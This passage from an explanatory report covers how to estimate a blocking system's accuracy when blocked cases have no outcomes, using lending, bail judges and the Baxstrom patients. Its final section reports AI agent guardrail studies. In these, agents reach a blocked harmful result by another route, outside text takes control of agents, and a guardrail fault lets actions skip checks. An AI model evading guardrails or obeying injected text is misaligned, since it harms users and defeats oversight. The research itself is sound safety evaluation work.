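| Z = 0 | 1,000 | 40 | 640 |

Let d be the number of defaulters in the population for each one who got a loan, and g the same number for repayers. Since Z has no influence on acceptance beyond the outcome, d and g are the same in both rows:

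120d + 320g = 1,000

40d + 640g = 1,000

The solution is d = 5 and g = 1.25, so the lender accepted one in five future defaulters and four in five future repayers. There were 5 × 160 = 800 defaulters, and the lender rejected 640 of them. It rejected 880 people in total, so its precision was 73%, which the shadow variable lets us calculate without releasing anyone. Assuming MAR given Z would have produced an estimate of only 19%.

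The method needs Z to predict default well. If default rates were 41% and 39% in the two groups instead of 60% and 20%, the two equations would be almost the same. Moving one observed default from the second group to the first would then reduce the estimated number of defaulters from 800 to about 615. With rates of 60% and 20%, the same change reduces the estimate only to about 788.

In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) looked for usable shadow variables in real lending data. A German bank received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. Bücker and colleagues analysed these data in 2013, using months at the current address as the shadow variable because it was the weakest predictor of acceptance. The 2026 study found that this variable hardly predicted default either. Its χ² statistic, which measures how much a feature improves a model's predictions,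 was 0.33, while the usual standard is 10.

This weakness makes it hard to estimate precisely how strongly acceptance depended on creditworthiness after allowing for the recorded features, as the 2013 analysis tried to do. In Bücker's reanalysis, the 95% range for that estimate puts a good applicant's odds of acceptance at anywhere from 1.6 to more than 600,000 times those of a bad applicant with the same record. Bücker warns that even this range may not have 95% coverage. At the fitted value, the weighted data have an effective sample size of 154.

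None of the bank's other 12 features was a good alternative. Four of the 13 showed no clear influence on acceptance, but they predicted default only weakly. Only the credit bureau score predicted default well enough, and it was also among the three strongest influences on acceptance.

Bücker found the same problem in the 2014 data from Lending Club, an American lending platform that published its declined applications. The data covered 1.84 million applications, of which 223,102 were funded. All six features he tested influenced acceptance. The credit score was the best predictor of default, but it influenced acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment. His screen can't prove that no shadow variable exists, since even a valid one can appear to influence acceptance when acceptance depends heavily on the outcome. But he argues that the result is to be expected, because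 a lender trying to predict default will use whatever predicts it, and a feature the lender uses can't be a shadow variable.

### Retraining on inferred outcomes

Inferred outcomes can do more damage when a lender keeps retraining on them. Bücker cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) as finding that reject inference can raise accuracy while recall collapses over a retraining cycle. The three-band example shows one way this could happen. A hard cutoff of 50% labels all 1,000 rejected applicants as repayers. In the new training data, the default rate in the high-risk band falls from 40% to 6%, so the next model may flag nobody. If it does, its recall is zero, but its accuracy on the lender's own labels is 93.5%, up from 87% on the accepted applicants before, because every label the lender added is a repayment.

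Without reject inference, accuracy isn't a reliable warning either. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, found that accuracy falls only slightly when models learn only from accepted borrowers.

Their 2026 study proposes approving a small share of rejected applicants and observing how they repay. Across two machine-learning methods and three real datasets, accuracy was highest when no rejected applicants were approved, but the quality of the model's rejections improved as more were. Approving 2–5% of them was enough to show how serious the feedback problem was, and they describe the cost as almost nothing. This is a strong argument for a lender to approve a few rejected applicants at random, but random release would do more damage in settings where the harm is worse than an unpaid loan.

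### Applying these methods to other harms

Other operators can also separate training from evaluation. An operator that keeps the features and scores of blocked actions can include those actions in its accuracy estimates, even if inferring their outcomes doesn't improve its predictor. Keeping these records has a drawback, though. Kozodoi and colleagues note that storing data on rejected applicants raises questions of privacy and consumer protection.

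Monedo's success depended partly on default being so common. If rejected applicants are at least as likely to default as accepted ones, their default rate must lie between 39% and 100%, so a prior in that range can be wrong by a factor of 2.6 at most. If one in 10,000 allowed actions causes severe harm, the same assumption leaves a range of 0.01% to 100% for blocked actions, and a prior could be wrong by a factor of 10,000. Rare harm is also a problem for self-learning, which needs enough harmful examples among allowed actions to learn what harmful actions look like. In the simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, its gains were largest when 2–5% of accepted loans defaulted and smaller when defaults were rarer.

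Default is also easy to define and record, because a lender's accounts show whether a borrower has missed three monthly payments. By contrast, an operator might not discover a leak of confidential data for years, and people may disagree about whether a false accusation caused serious harm. Some outcomes are then missing or wrong even for allowed actions, and a prior calibrated on those outcomes will carry their errors over to blocked actions.

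Running a second detector and keeping its results from the gate doesn't provide a usable shadow variable if the gate blocks every flagged action. If the gate is fully automatic, the exclusion condition holds because the second detector can't influence the gate's decisions. But positivity fails, so the shadow-variable equations have no outcomes among the flagged actions to scale up, however well the second detector predicts harm.

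## What do past differences in decisions reveal about blocked cases?

Reject inference needs outside information about blocked cases, and differences between past decisions sometimes provide it by accident. Two judges may treat the same kind of defendant differently, or a company may move its threshold. Some cases then go ahead that would otherwise have been blocked, and researchers can check the predictions for those cases against their outcomes.

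### Lenient and strict judges

In many courts, defendants go before whichever judge is on duty. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a methods guide for economists, notes that such assignments are often deliberately random, for fairness, or close to random because decision-makers rotate through shifts. Lenient and strict judges therefore receive comparable defendants, so a lenient judge's records include outcomes for some of the people a strict judge would detain. A payment company has similar data if its fraud analysts each take the next flagged payment in the queue.

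In an invented example, two judges decide 1,000 cases each. The harm is failing to appear in court, which only released defendants can do.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 900 | 700 |
| Released and failed to appear | 90 | 56 |

Since the cases are comparable, about the same number of defendants in each group, T, would fail to appear if released. The lenient judge detained T − 90 of them and the strict judge detained T − 56, which is 34 more, whatever T is. The strict judge detained 200 more people overall, so 166 of the extra detentions were unnecessary. We can calculate the difference between the two judges' errors from the records, but not how many errors either judge made.

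Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result for randomized comparisons of two ways of making decisions. As D'Amour explains, an analyst can use it to weigh the two kinds of error explicitly. If an unnecessary detention is ℓ times as bad as a missed court date, the strict judge does better only if 166ℓ is less than 34, or ℓ is below about 0.2.

*Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a randomized comparison of this kind. A judge received the recommendation of a pretrial risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in a random selection of cases and decided the rest without it. Comparing the two groups can show whether the recommendation changed the judge's errors. The raw outcomes can't show how accurate the score itself is, because nobody knows what defendants given cash bail would have done if released without bail.

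### The harm rate among borderline defendants

Dividing 34 by 200 gives an estimate that 17% of the borderline defendants, those whom one judge would release and the other would detain, would fail to appear if released. Economists call this approach a leniency design. They use each judge's release rate as an instrument, meaning something that affects who goes free but has no other connection with the outcome. The second condition fails if, for example, lenient judges also set earlier court dates, because defendants might then appear more often for a reason unrelated to their release.

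Analysts need to use the release rates carefully when each judge has decided only a few cases. If an analyst estimates a judge's leniency from ten cases, the decision about each defendant makes up a tenth of the estimate. Whatever the judge noticed about that defendant then affects the instrument, which should depend only on the judge. *Leniency Designs* recommends an estimator called UJIVE, which leaves out each case when calculating the leniency used for that case.

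The 17% estimate also depends on the assumption that the strict judge would detain everyone the lenient judge detains, plus 200 more. Suppose instead that the strict judge would release 30 of the lenient judge's 100 detainees, and 15 of those 30 would fail to appear. The strict judge would also detain 230 people the lenient judge releases, 49 of whom would fail to appear. The strict judge would still detain 200 more people overall (230 − 30) and prevent 34 more failures to appear (49 − 15). But the harm rate is 21% among the 230 and 50% among the 30, so 17% is not the rate for either group.

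*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives a more extreme example with judges deciding negligence cases. Each judge hears 1,000 cases, and in 600 of them the person was negligent. One judge finds 570 negligent people and 20 others liable. Another finds 330 negligent people and 180 others liable. The first judge therefore finds 80 more people liable and catches 240 more negligent people. Dividing 240 by 80 implies that 300% of the additional people found liable were negligent, which is impossible. The first judge is better at telling the two groups apart, so the judges differ in skill as well as strictness. A smaller difference in skill could produce a believable percentage that is still wrong.

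### Contraction

The lenient judge's records can also test a predictive model that no court has used. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) introduced a method called contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In the example, it works as follows:

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate, here the one who released 900 of 1,000 defendants.
2. Set aside the 100 defendants that judge detained, since their outcomes are unknown.
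3. Use the model to rank the 900 released defendants from riskiest to safest.
4. Remove the riskiest until the number left matches the release rate of a stricter judge. To reach 700, the analyst removes 200.
5. Count the failures among those 700, divide by all 1,000 cases, and compare the result with the stricter judge's failure rate.

Suppose 60 of the 90 failures were among the 200 defendants removed. The remaining 30 give a failure rate of 3.0%, compared with 5.6% for the strict judge at the same release rate. With 1,000 cases per judge, a rough 95% interval for the difference is 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points.

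Unlike weighting, contraction doesn't require the records to contain everything the judges noticed. It does require that the judges hear comparable cases and that one lenient judge has heard enough of them, and it can only test release rates below that judge's own. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* calls the method a heuristic and reports that researchers have used it to show that algorithms could outperform some judges.

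However, the 3.0% describes a rule that detains everyone the lenient judge detained, plus another 200 people chosen by the model. A court that replaced its judges with the model would use a different rule. Suppose the model ranked all 1,000 defendants itself, detained 300 and released 700. The lenient judge detained 40 of those 700 and released the other 660, of whom 25 failed to appear. If none of the 40 would have failed to appear, the model's failure rate is 2.5%. If all of them would have, it is 6.5%, which is worse than the strict judge's. Rambachan and colleagues describe contraction as returning one point from the range of values the data allow.

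That range is four percentage points wide, which is the share of cases that the judge blocked and the model would allow. D'Amour shows that adding a second decision-maker can narrow it. Suppose that, in the other group, the strict judge released 560 of the defendants whom the model would release, and 30 of those 560 failed to appear. Since the groups are comparable, at least 30 of the model's 700 would fail to appear, which raises the lower limit from 2.5% to 3.0%. The upper limit still comes from the lenient judge, who released 635 of the 700 who then appeared in court. Using both judges improves on contraction, which relies only on the most lenient one.

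The analyst can't add the two judges' 25 and 30 failures together, because they may involve the same kinds of people. Courts seldom record how two judges would have decided the same case. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) bounds what would happen if strict judges had to meet a release quota. To gauge how similar judges' assessments are, it uses a benchmark from a São Paulo appeal court, where panels of judges rule on the same criminal cases.

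### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If a judge released every defendant, no outcomes would be missing. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022) and related work on algorithms, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimate the misconduct rate such a judge would see, using the near-random assignment of bail judges in New York City. In outline, they plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, fit a curve and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The height of the curve at that point is their estimate of the misconduct rate among all defendants.

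Add a third judge to the example, who released 800 of 1,000 defendants, 68 of whom failed to appear.

| Release rate | Failure rate among those released |
|---|---|
| 70% | 8.0% |
| 80% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 10.0% |
| 100%, by the best-fitting straight line | 10.8% |
| 100%, by a quadratic curve through all three points | 12.5% |

The two curves differ by less than two percentage points, but they give very different estimates of the lenient judge's precision. On the straight line, about 108 of every 1,000 defendants would fail to appear. The lenient judge released 90 of those 108, so about 18 of the 100 people detained would have failed to appear. On the quadratic curve, 35 would have. Data from three judges can't show which shape is right, and even with hundreds of judges the answer depends on how many of them release nearly everyone.

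If the analyst assumes nothing about the curve's shape, the lenient judge's records can only narrow the overall rate to between 9%, if none of the 100 detainees would have failed, and 19%, if all of them would have. For a judge who released 99% of defendants, the range would be only one point wide, so the curve would hardly matter. Rambachan and colleagues place the method in the tradition of "identification at infinity", in which economists learn about a whole population from people who were almost certain to be selected.

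To test a predictor this way, the analyst can draw the curve using only the defendants it flags. The curve's height at a 100% release rate then estimates the predictor's precision. Judges probably detain a larger share of these defendants, though, so the analyst has to extrapolate further. Even a judge who releases 90% of all defendants may release only half of those the predictor flags.

### Changes in the threshold

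A fully automatic gate treats all actions with the same score alike, so it has no equivalent of a lenient judge. But its operator may change the threshold. In the running example, suppose 15,000 of the 100,000 blocked payments scored between 50 and 60. The next month, the operator raises the threshold to 60. Another 15,000 payments score in that range, and 5,000 of them turn out to be fraudulent.

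If the two months are alike, about 5,000 of the first month's blocked payments in that range were also fraudulent. Precision at a threshold of 50 would then be between 5% and 90%, depending on how many of the 85,000 payments that scored above 60 were fraudulent. But the months may differ, since thieves may attempt more payments once they discover that more go through. An operator can check for this by comparing the number of payments in the range, and the fraud rate just below 50, across the two months.

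A software fault that turns the gate off for an afternoon reveals more, because it lets through payments with every score. So does the period before the gate existed, if the operator kept the features needed to score those payments. But an afternoon may include few payments with high scores, and old payments show only how well the predictor would have detected the fraud of that time. A fault is also useful only if nobody exploited it, because a thief who noticed that the gate was off would change the mix of payments.

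When the threshold has never moved, an analyst can compare payments just below it with payments just above it. A payment scoring 49.9 is almost the same as one scoring 50.1, but the gate allows the first and blocks the second. A regression discontinuity design uses this to estimate the effect of blocking. If cardholders just below the threshold lose an average of $30 to fraud over the next month and those just above it lose $18, the block saves about $12 per cardholder, after counting any losses from thieves who tried again.

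The same design estimates the harm rate at the threshold. In the running example, 15% of the payments that scored between 40 and 50 were fraudulent. If the rate reaches 20% just below 50, about 20% of payments scoring just above 50 would also have been fraudulent, as long as the fraud rate doesn't jump at that score. It could jump if thieves learned the threshold and adjusted their payments to score just below it. An unusually large number of payments scoring 49 would be a sign of this.

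Neither estimate applies to a payment scoring 80. The comparison works because payments with nearly equal scores are alike, but a payment scoring 80 is unlike one scoring 49. With more data, the analyst can use a narrower range around 50 and estimate the rate there more precisely, but still learns nothing about higher scores. Most of the errors that matter to a gate's operator may be far from the threshold, among high-scoring payments whose blocks nobody has questioned.

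### The Baxstrom patients

In rare cases, an outside decision releases nearly everyone an institution had blocked. Johnnie Baxstrom was serving a prison sentence in New York when officials moved him to a hospital for prisoners with mental illness, and they kept him there after his sentence expired. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that the state had denied him equal protection of the law by holding him without the jury review available to others facing civil commitment, or a hearing on whether he was dangerously mentally ill.

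The ruling also affected others in his position, and New York transferred 967 patients from two high-security hospitals to ordinary civil hospitals, for which it had considered them too dangerous. The group is unusually valuable as a test because the transfers did not depend on anyone's private judgement about each patient, so doctors could not choose only the safest.

The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for about four years and described the results in *Careers of the Criminally Insane* (1974). The apparent precision of the original judgement depends on what counts as harm:

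| Outcome | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Assaulted someone, in a civil hospital or in the community | about 20% |
| Returned to a hospital for the criminally insane | under 3% |
| Convicted of any crime, among 121 released to the community | 9 of 121 |
| Convicted of a violent crime, among the same 121 | 1 of 121 |

The first two rows cover the four years after transfer. The last two cover 121 patients who had spent about two and a half years in the community on average. Under the broadest definition, roughly four in five patients held as dangerous did not commit a recorded assault.

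Several features of the case weaken this conclusion. The patients were about 47 years old on average, and many had spent years in confinement. Violence tends to decline with age, so some may have been dangerous when doctors first confined them but not in 1966. The study is therefore better evidence about the decision to keep holding them than about the original decision. Critics have also argued that the hospitals held many patients out of administrative habit, without making careful predictions about them.

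Most importantly, the transfers moved patients to civil hospitals rather than releasing them, and about half the patients in the follow-up sample never left hospital during the study. Staff, locked doors and medication may have prevented violence that would have occurred outside. The 121 who did leave were not a fair sample of the whole group, because hospital staff chose whom to discharge. Their low conviction rates may partly reflect good decisions by the staff.

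The records also miss some violence, because victims don't report every assault and hospital staff don't write all of them down. Convictions capture even fewer. But the records would have to miss three in five violent patients for the true share of violent patients to reach half. Undetected violence alone can't easily explain a large majority of false alarms, although it might explain more of them in combination with continued confinement.

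Most prisoners who are denied parole leave prison when their sentences expire, which allows a milder version of the same test. Researchers can then compare their later arrests with a risk score's predictions. As with the Baxstrom patients, the test describes people who are older than they were when the board refused them.

### Bounds for a gate with no releases

Many gates have never had an outage, a change of threshold or a court ruling to reveal their mistakes. Their operators can still calculate the range of accuracy consistent with the logs. For the payment gate, which allowed 900,000 payments, 10,000 of them fraudulent, precision could be anywhere from 0 to 1 and recall from 0 to 0.91. The economist Charles Manski developed the theory of such worst-case bounds. They require no assumption about the blocked cases but rarely settle a practical question.

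The bounds on precision and recall narrow a little under the weak assumption that the blocked payments were, on average, at least as likely to be fraudulent as the allowed ones. The fraud rate among allowed payments was 1.1%, so at least 1,111 of the 100,000 blocked payments were fraudulent. Precision is then at least 1.1%, and recall is at least 1,111 / 11,111, or 10%. An operator would expect the same figures from blocking a random tenth of all payments, so the assumption only rules out a predictor that is worse than chance.

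A stronger assumption is that fraud never becomes less common as the score rises. If 20% of payments scoring just below 50 are fraudulent, at least 20% of the blocked payments must be too, so precision is at least 20% and recall at least 67%. If the operator once raised the threshold to 60 and found that 33% of payments scoring between 50 and 60 were fraudulent, the lower limits rise to 33% for precision and 77% for recall.

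| Assumption about blocked payments | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 0–91% |
| At least as harmful on average as allowed payments | 1.1–100% | 10–91% |
| Harm never falls as the score rises | 20–100% | 67–91% |
| The same, with results from a threshold of 60 | 33–90% | 77–90% |

The threshold results also lower the upper limits, because they show that 10,000 of the payments between 50 and 60 were legitimate.

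However, the stronger assumption takes for granted part of what the operator wants to test. A fraud model might give its highest scores to honest customers travelling abroad, and the fraud rate would then fall at the top of the scale. Schubert and colleagues examined heart models that ranked tested patients fairly well but ranked untested patients in the wrong order. An operator can check whether harm rises with the score only among allowed payments, whose outcomes are already in the logs.

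### Limiting the influence of hidden information

Rambachan and colleagues turn assumptions about hidden information into bounds on almost any measure of accuracy. For actions with recorded features x, let μ₁(x) be the harm rate among those that went ahead and π₀(x) the share that were blocked. Let δ(x) be the harm rate among the blocked ones minus the harm rate among the allowed ones. The overall harm rate for these actions is

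P(Y = 1 | x) = μ₁(x) + π₀(x)δ(x)

The logs supply everything except δ(x). Setting it to zero everywhere means assuming that outcomes are missing at random (MAR), and letting it take any possible value gives the worst-case bounds. Between these extremes, an analyst can assume that blocked actions are between Γ₁ and Γ₂ times as likely to cause harm as allowed actions with the same record:

(Γ₁ − 1)μ₁(x) ≤ δ(x) ≤ (Γ₂ − 1)μ₁(x)

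Many accuracy measures are averages of the form β₀ + β₁Y, where β₀ and β₁ depend only on the recorded features and the score. To estimate precision, for example, β₀ is zero and β₁ is 1 divided by the share of actions the predictor flags, or zero for actions it doesn't flag. With δ₁ and δ₂ as the lower and upper limits on δ(x), the highest value the measure could take is

E[β₀ + β₁μ₁ + π₀ × max(β₁δ₁, β₁δ₂)]

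and replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest. For squared error, β₀ is s² and β₁ is 1 − 2s, where s is the predicted probability. An additional harm increases the error when s is below one half and reduces it when s is above, so the upper bound assumes as much hidden harm as possible among actions with low predictions and as little as possible among those with high ones.

For the lender that sorted its applicants into three risk bands, parcelling with multipliers of 1 and 2 gave estimates of 305 and 610 defaulters among the 1,000 rejected applicants. With Γ₁ = 1 and Γ₂ = 2, the precision of the lender's rejections could be anywhere from 30.5% to 61%. These bounds require the lender to assume only a range for the multiplier, whereas parcelling requires a single value.

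Recall is more complicated because the unknown harms appear in both its numerator and its denominator. Suppose a new model would flag only the high-risk band. Between 280 and 520 people in that band would default, and between 155 and 220 in the other two combined. Recall is lowest when hidden risk is small in the flagged band and large elsewhere, at 280 / (280 + 220), or 56%. It is highest in the opposite case, at 520 / (520 + 155), or 77%. Using one multiplier for all three bands would give a range of 64% to 70%, which is too narrow if loan officers' hidden information mattered more for some applicants than for others. Rambachan and colleagues solve the general problem with linear programming.

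They applied the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019. About a third resulted in loans, and 2.0% of those defaulted within five months. Some outcomes were missing because the bank refused the application, and others because the applicant declined the offer, perhaps for a better one elsewhere. They trained a credit score on the funded loans and tested how much its apparent accuracy depended on the unfunded applications. They assumed that unfunded applicants would have been at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same record.

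| Most that unfunded applications could exceed funded ones in default risk | AUROC | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal risk | 0.637 | 0.143 |
| 1.5 times | 0.575–0.705 | not given |
| 2 times | not given | 0.138–0.182 |

Even a moderate amount of hidden information leaves it unclear whether the score ranks applicants only slightly better than chance or fairly well. The squared errors are also surprisingly high. If 2% of loans default, predicting 2% for everyone would give a squared error of about 0.02. The score's probabilities may have been far too high, or the test sample may have contained a higher share of defaults. The differences in squared error between assumptions are therefore easier to interpret than the errors themselves.

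The choice of assumption would also affect customers. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, assuming that unfunded applications could be up to twice as risky would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

The logs don't show which value of Γ₂ is right, but an analyst can use a sensitivity analysis to find the breakdown value, at which a conclusion no longer holds. Among funded loans, the score's squared error was 0.169 for applicants with incomes below the median and 0.136 for those above. The ranges for the two groups begin to overlap only when unfunded applications could be 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones, so the breakdown value is 1.69. Someone who thinks the true ratio is at most 1.3 can therefore accept that the score has a larger squared error for poorer applicants, while someone who thinks it could be 2 cannot. Measured by AUROC, the score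 did better for the poorer group (0.616, compared with 0.603 for the richer one), but that difference disappeared once the ratio could reach 1.25.

These bounds still require positivity. If the gate blocks every action with features x, no allowed action has the same record, so μ₁(x), the quantity Γ multiplies, doesn't exist. An operator of a fully automatic gate can instead compare blocked actions with the average allowed action, as in the calculation that gave 1.1%, or with actions just below the threshold. In both cases, Γ has to cover the difference in score as well as any hidden information, and it's hard to know how large that combined difference could be.

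### Treating expert agreement as the answer

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' own decisions to fill in missing outcomes. They reason that when experienced people nearly always make the same decision about a certain kind of case, that decision is probably right. The method trains a model to estimate the probability that the experts would make the decision that reveals the outcome. If that probability is below a small cutoff, such as 5%, the method records the experts' judgement as if it were the true outcome. Weighting can then correct for the remaining cases, as long as no hidden information influenced the decisions.

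The method was tested on calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. The records show whether the authorities placed a child outside the home within two years, but only for reports that staff investigated. The method therefore labels a report as harmless if staff almost never investigate reports like it. For a payment gate, it would instead label a payment as fraudulent if reviewers almost always refused similar ones.

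On the real data, adding these labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because few reports were so clearly unimportant that staff would almost certainly dismiss them. The labels did help in a second test with partly artificial data. There, a model trained only on investigated reports gave misleading scores to reports that staff would confidently dismiss, and adding the labels corrected those scores. Because the team had constructed the data so that the confident dismissals were right, the test shows only that the method can pass on expert knowledge when the experts have it.

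De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a misconception. They also propose a way to use agreement without assuming the experts are right. An analyst trains one model to predict the experts' decisions and another to predict outcomes, then looks for cases where the experts' confident decisions conflict with the outcome model's predictions. The experts, the outcome model, or both must be wrong about these cases, which makes the cases worth investigating more closely.

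The labelling method is completely circular when the gate is automatic. The gate blocks every flagged payment, so its decisions are perfectly consistent, and the method would give even a predictor that flagged payments at random a precision of 100%. If human reviewers can see the score and tend to defer to it, the result may be nearly the same.

Agreement among people can mislead an analyst just as badly. Before 1966, New York's high-security hospitals consistently kept the Baxstrom patients confined. An analyst who treated that consistency as evidence would have labelled all 967 patients as dangerous and calculated the hospitals' precision as 100%, but about 20% later committed a recorded assault.

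## What changes when the blocked action belongs to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses one action after another, such as running a command or editing a file, until it finishes a task. Blocking a payment usually ends the transaction, but an agent continues after a block and can reword the command, use a different tool or drop part of the task. A gate may also flag several actions in one run, and its decision about the first can change what the agent proposes next. The outcome table no longer fits because it assumes one decision and one outcome per case.

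People who build agents call such a gate a guardrail. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a desktop computer. Before each action runs, the guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action. It classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and blocks the last two. People labelled 324 actions from the same information, and the best guardrail, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched 79.9% of the labels. Of those actions, 58 came from tasks with added hazards, such as extra browsing history that a careless clean-up would delete. None of the four guardrails matched more than 57% of the labels on these.

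Other guardrails predict further ahead. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses the run so far to estimate the probability that a safety rule will continue to hold. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines a "safe set" of situations from which some course of action still avoids failure. Once an agent leaves that set, it will eventually fail whatever it does. The action that causes the harm can therefore come many steps before anything visibly goes wrong.

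### Cautious bounds on harm

A single probability can hide disagreement between plausible theories of the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes blocking actions according to a cautious upper bound on the probability of harm. If several theories fit the data equally well and one of them is true, the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts is at least as high as the true one, even if nobody knows which theory is true.

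In practice, theories are rarely equally plausible, so the method also uses each theory's posterior (its probability given the data). An invented example has three theories about one proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm if the action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is about 5%, so a gate with a 10% threshold would allow the action. The paper's first bound instead uses the harm probability from the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Here that theory is C, so the bound is 60% and the gate blocks the action. With enough independent observations from an unchanging source, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

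An agent's observations don't meet that condition, because its own changing behaviour affects what it sees. The second bound, which allows for this, is the highest harm probability among a set of theories. A theory is in the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all more plausible theories. The bound is 5% with α = 0.1, which excludes C, and 60% with α = 0.04, which includes it.

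The guarantee applies only if the true theory is among the candidates. In that case, the probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the operator sets α below δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the set and the bound is never below the true probability of harm.

Bengio and colleagues tried this on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that "explodes" if a payout exceeds a limit. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely reward patterns, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it rejected few and the machine exploded often. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail using the weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

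Selective labels can make this caution permanent. If theories A, B and C differ only about an action that the gate always blocks, no observation will change their relative plausibility, and the bound will stay at 60%. Releasing one such action without harm would lower C's posterior from 5% to about 2%. With α = 0.04, C would then drop out and the bound would fall to 5%. But a single release has a 40% chance of being harmless even if C is true, so the gate could easily exclude C by mistake. With α = 0.001, C would drop out only after five harmless releases in a row, an outcome with a 1% chance if C is true.

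*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design, a guardrail that blocks an action if it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system abstained. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the probability of harm is 2% after acting and 1% after abstaining, acting raises the log-odds by about 0.7. The paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically understates danger. However, its safety result is relative to the Bayesian posterior, and it leaves open whether the data are good enough for that posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

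### What released outcomes can test about a bound

A bound is meant to be at least as high as the true probability of harm. An operator can partly test this without releasing any blocked actions, because actions with low bounds are allowed anyway. If 10,000 allowed actions each have a bound of 1%, at most about 100 should cause harm. If 150 do, the bound is too low for at least some of them.

Releasing flagged actions mainly tests whether the gate is too cautious. If the upper bounds on the probability of harm average 60% across 300 released actions, and 15 of those actions (5%) cause harm, every bound may be valid, but the average bound is 12 times the observed rate. No outcome could refute a bound of 100%. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit such overcaution as an open problem.

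A bound can pass a test on total harms and still be far too low for the most dangerous actions. Suppose 9,900 of those 10,000 allowed actions are harmless and the other 100 each have a 50% chance of causing harm. About 50 harms will occur, well below the limit of 100, although the bound is 50 times too low for the dangerous actions. Similarly, in the slot-machine experiment with large values of α, the bound was usually high enough across all actions but usually too low for those with a true harm probability of 50%. The team could see this because it had set the true probabilities, but a real operator sees only whether harm occurred, so it has to check the bound separately for different kinds of action.

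Data from one deployment can't verify two other parts of the claim. The 95% in the guarantee refers to many possible histories of data, and a deployment provides only one. Also, while the recording works, "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" fit the outcomes equally well. If an agent later finds a way to cause harm without triggering the record, the two descriptions will differ, but no earlier release will have shown the difference.

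The 2026 design also forbids operators from choosing between versions of a predictor by their errors after deployment, to avoid rewarding a predictor for steering events. Observed consequences can be used in training only as part of a later, larger dataset. An operator could therefore publish an accuracy estimate based on released actions, but couldn't use it to choose between two versions from the same training run.

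### Harm if allowed and harm prevented

When an OSGuard guardrail blocks an action, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. The run ends if the guardrail rejects three proposals in the same state. The flagged action's outcome remains unknown, but if the agent finds an acceptable alternative, the run continues and has its own outcome.

Randomized release can then measure two quantities. For example, a gate might flag one action in each of 10,000 runs and release 5% of those actions.

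| Gate's decision | Runs | Runs that end in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| Blocked | 9,500 | 2,850 (30%) |

If the flagged action caused the harm in all 200 released runs, the predictor's precision is 40%. But the gate reduces the share of runs that end in harm by only 10 percentage points, because many blocked agents reach the same harmful result another way. A rough 95% interval for the reduction is 6 to 14 points.

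Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan measured the effect of blocking on 45 complete tasks. Each task had a safe way to finish and a tempting unsafe shortcut. After each run, a program checked for specific damage, such as changed files, loosened permissions or exposed private content.

| Result | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with a safety violation | 17 | 15 |
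| Stopped after three rejected proposals | not applicable | 2 |

The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had previously succeeded. The improvement comes from only two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. These checks measure outcomes, unlike the labels on single actions, but they detect only the kinds of damage that the researchers anticipated.

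What happens after a block can also depend on whether the block was correct. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran agents with and without AttriGuard, a guardrail meant to stop outside text from taking control of an agent. They paired each of 14 tasks with three kinds of outside text and ran each pairing five times with the guardrail and five times without it, for 420 runs in all. When the outside text contradicted the user, the tracked unauthorized result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the guardrail and 2 of 70 with it. The 95% interval for the reduction is 4 to 43 percentage points.

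In those runs, AttriGuard blocked 13 of the unauthorized actions, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. It also blocked nine authorized actions, and all nine runs failed to produce the authorized result. The numbers are small, but they show why an operator has to follow the run after a block, since the harm from a wrongful block depends on whether the agent can recover.

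A block can even change later checks. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, one kind of intervention let the next batch of actions skip the usual check. In the affected runs, 18 of 168 sensitive actions went ahead unchecked. An analyst who assumed that the guardrail had assessed every action would assign the wrong propensity to those 18. The team found the fault afterward and attributes it to that version only.

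### Sequences of flagged actions

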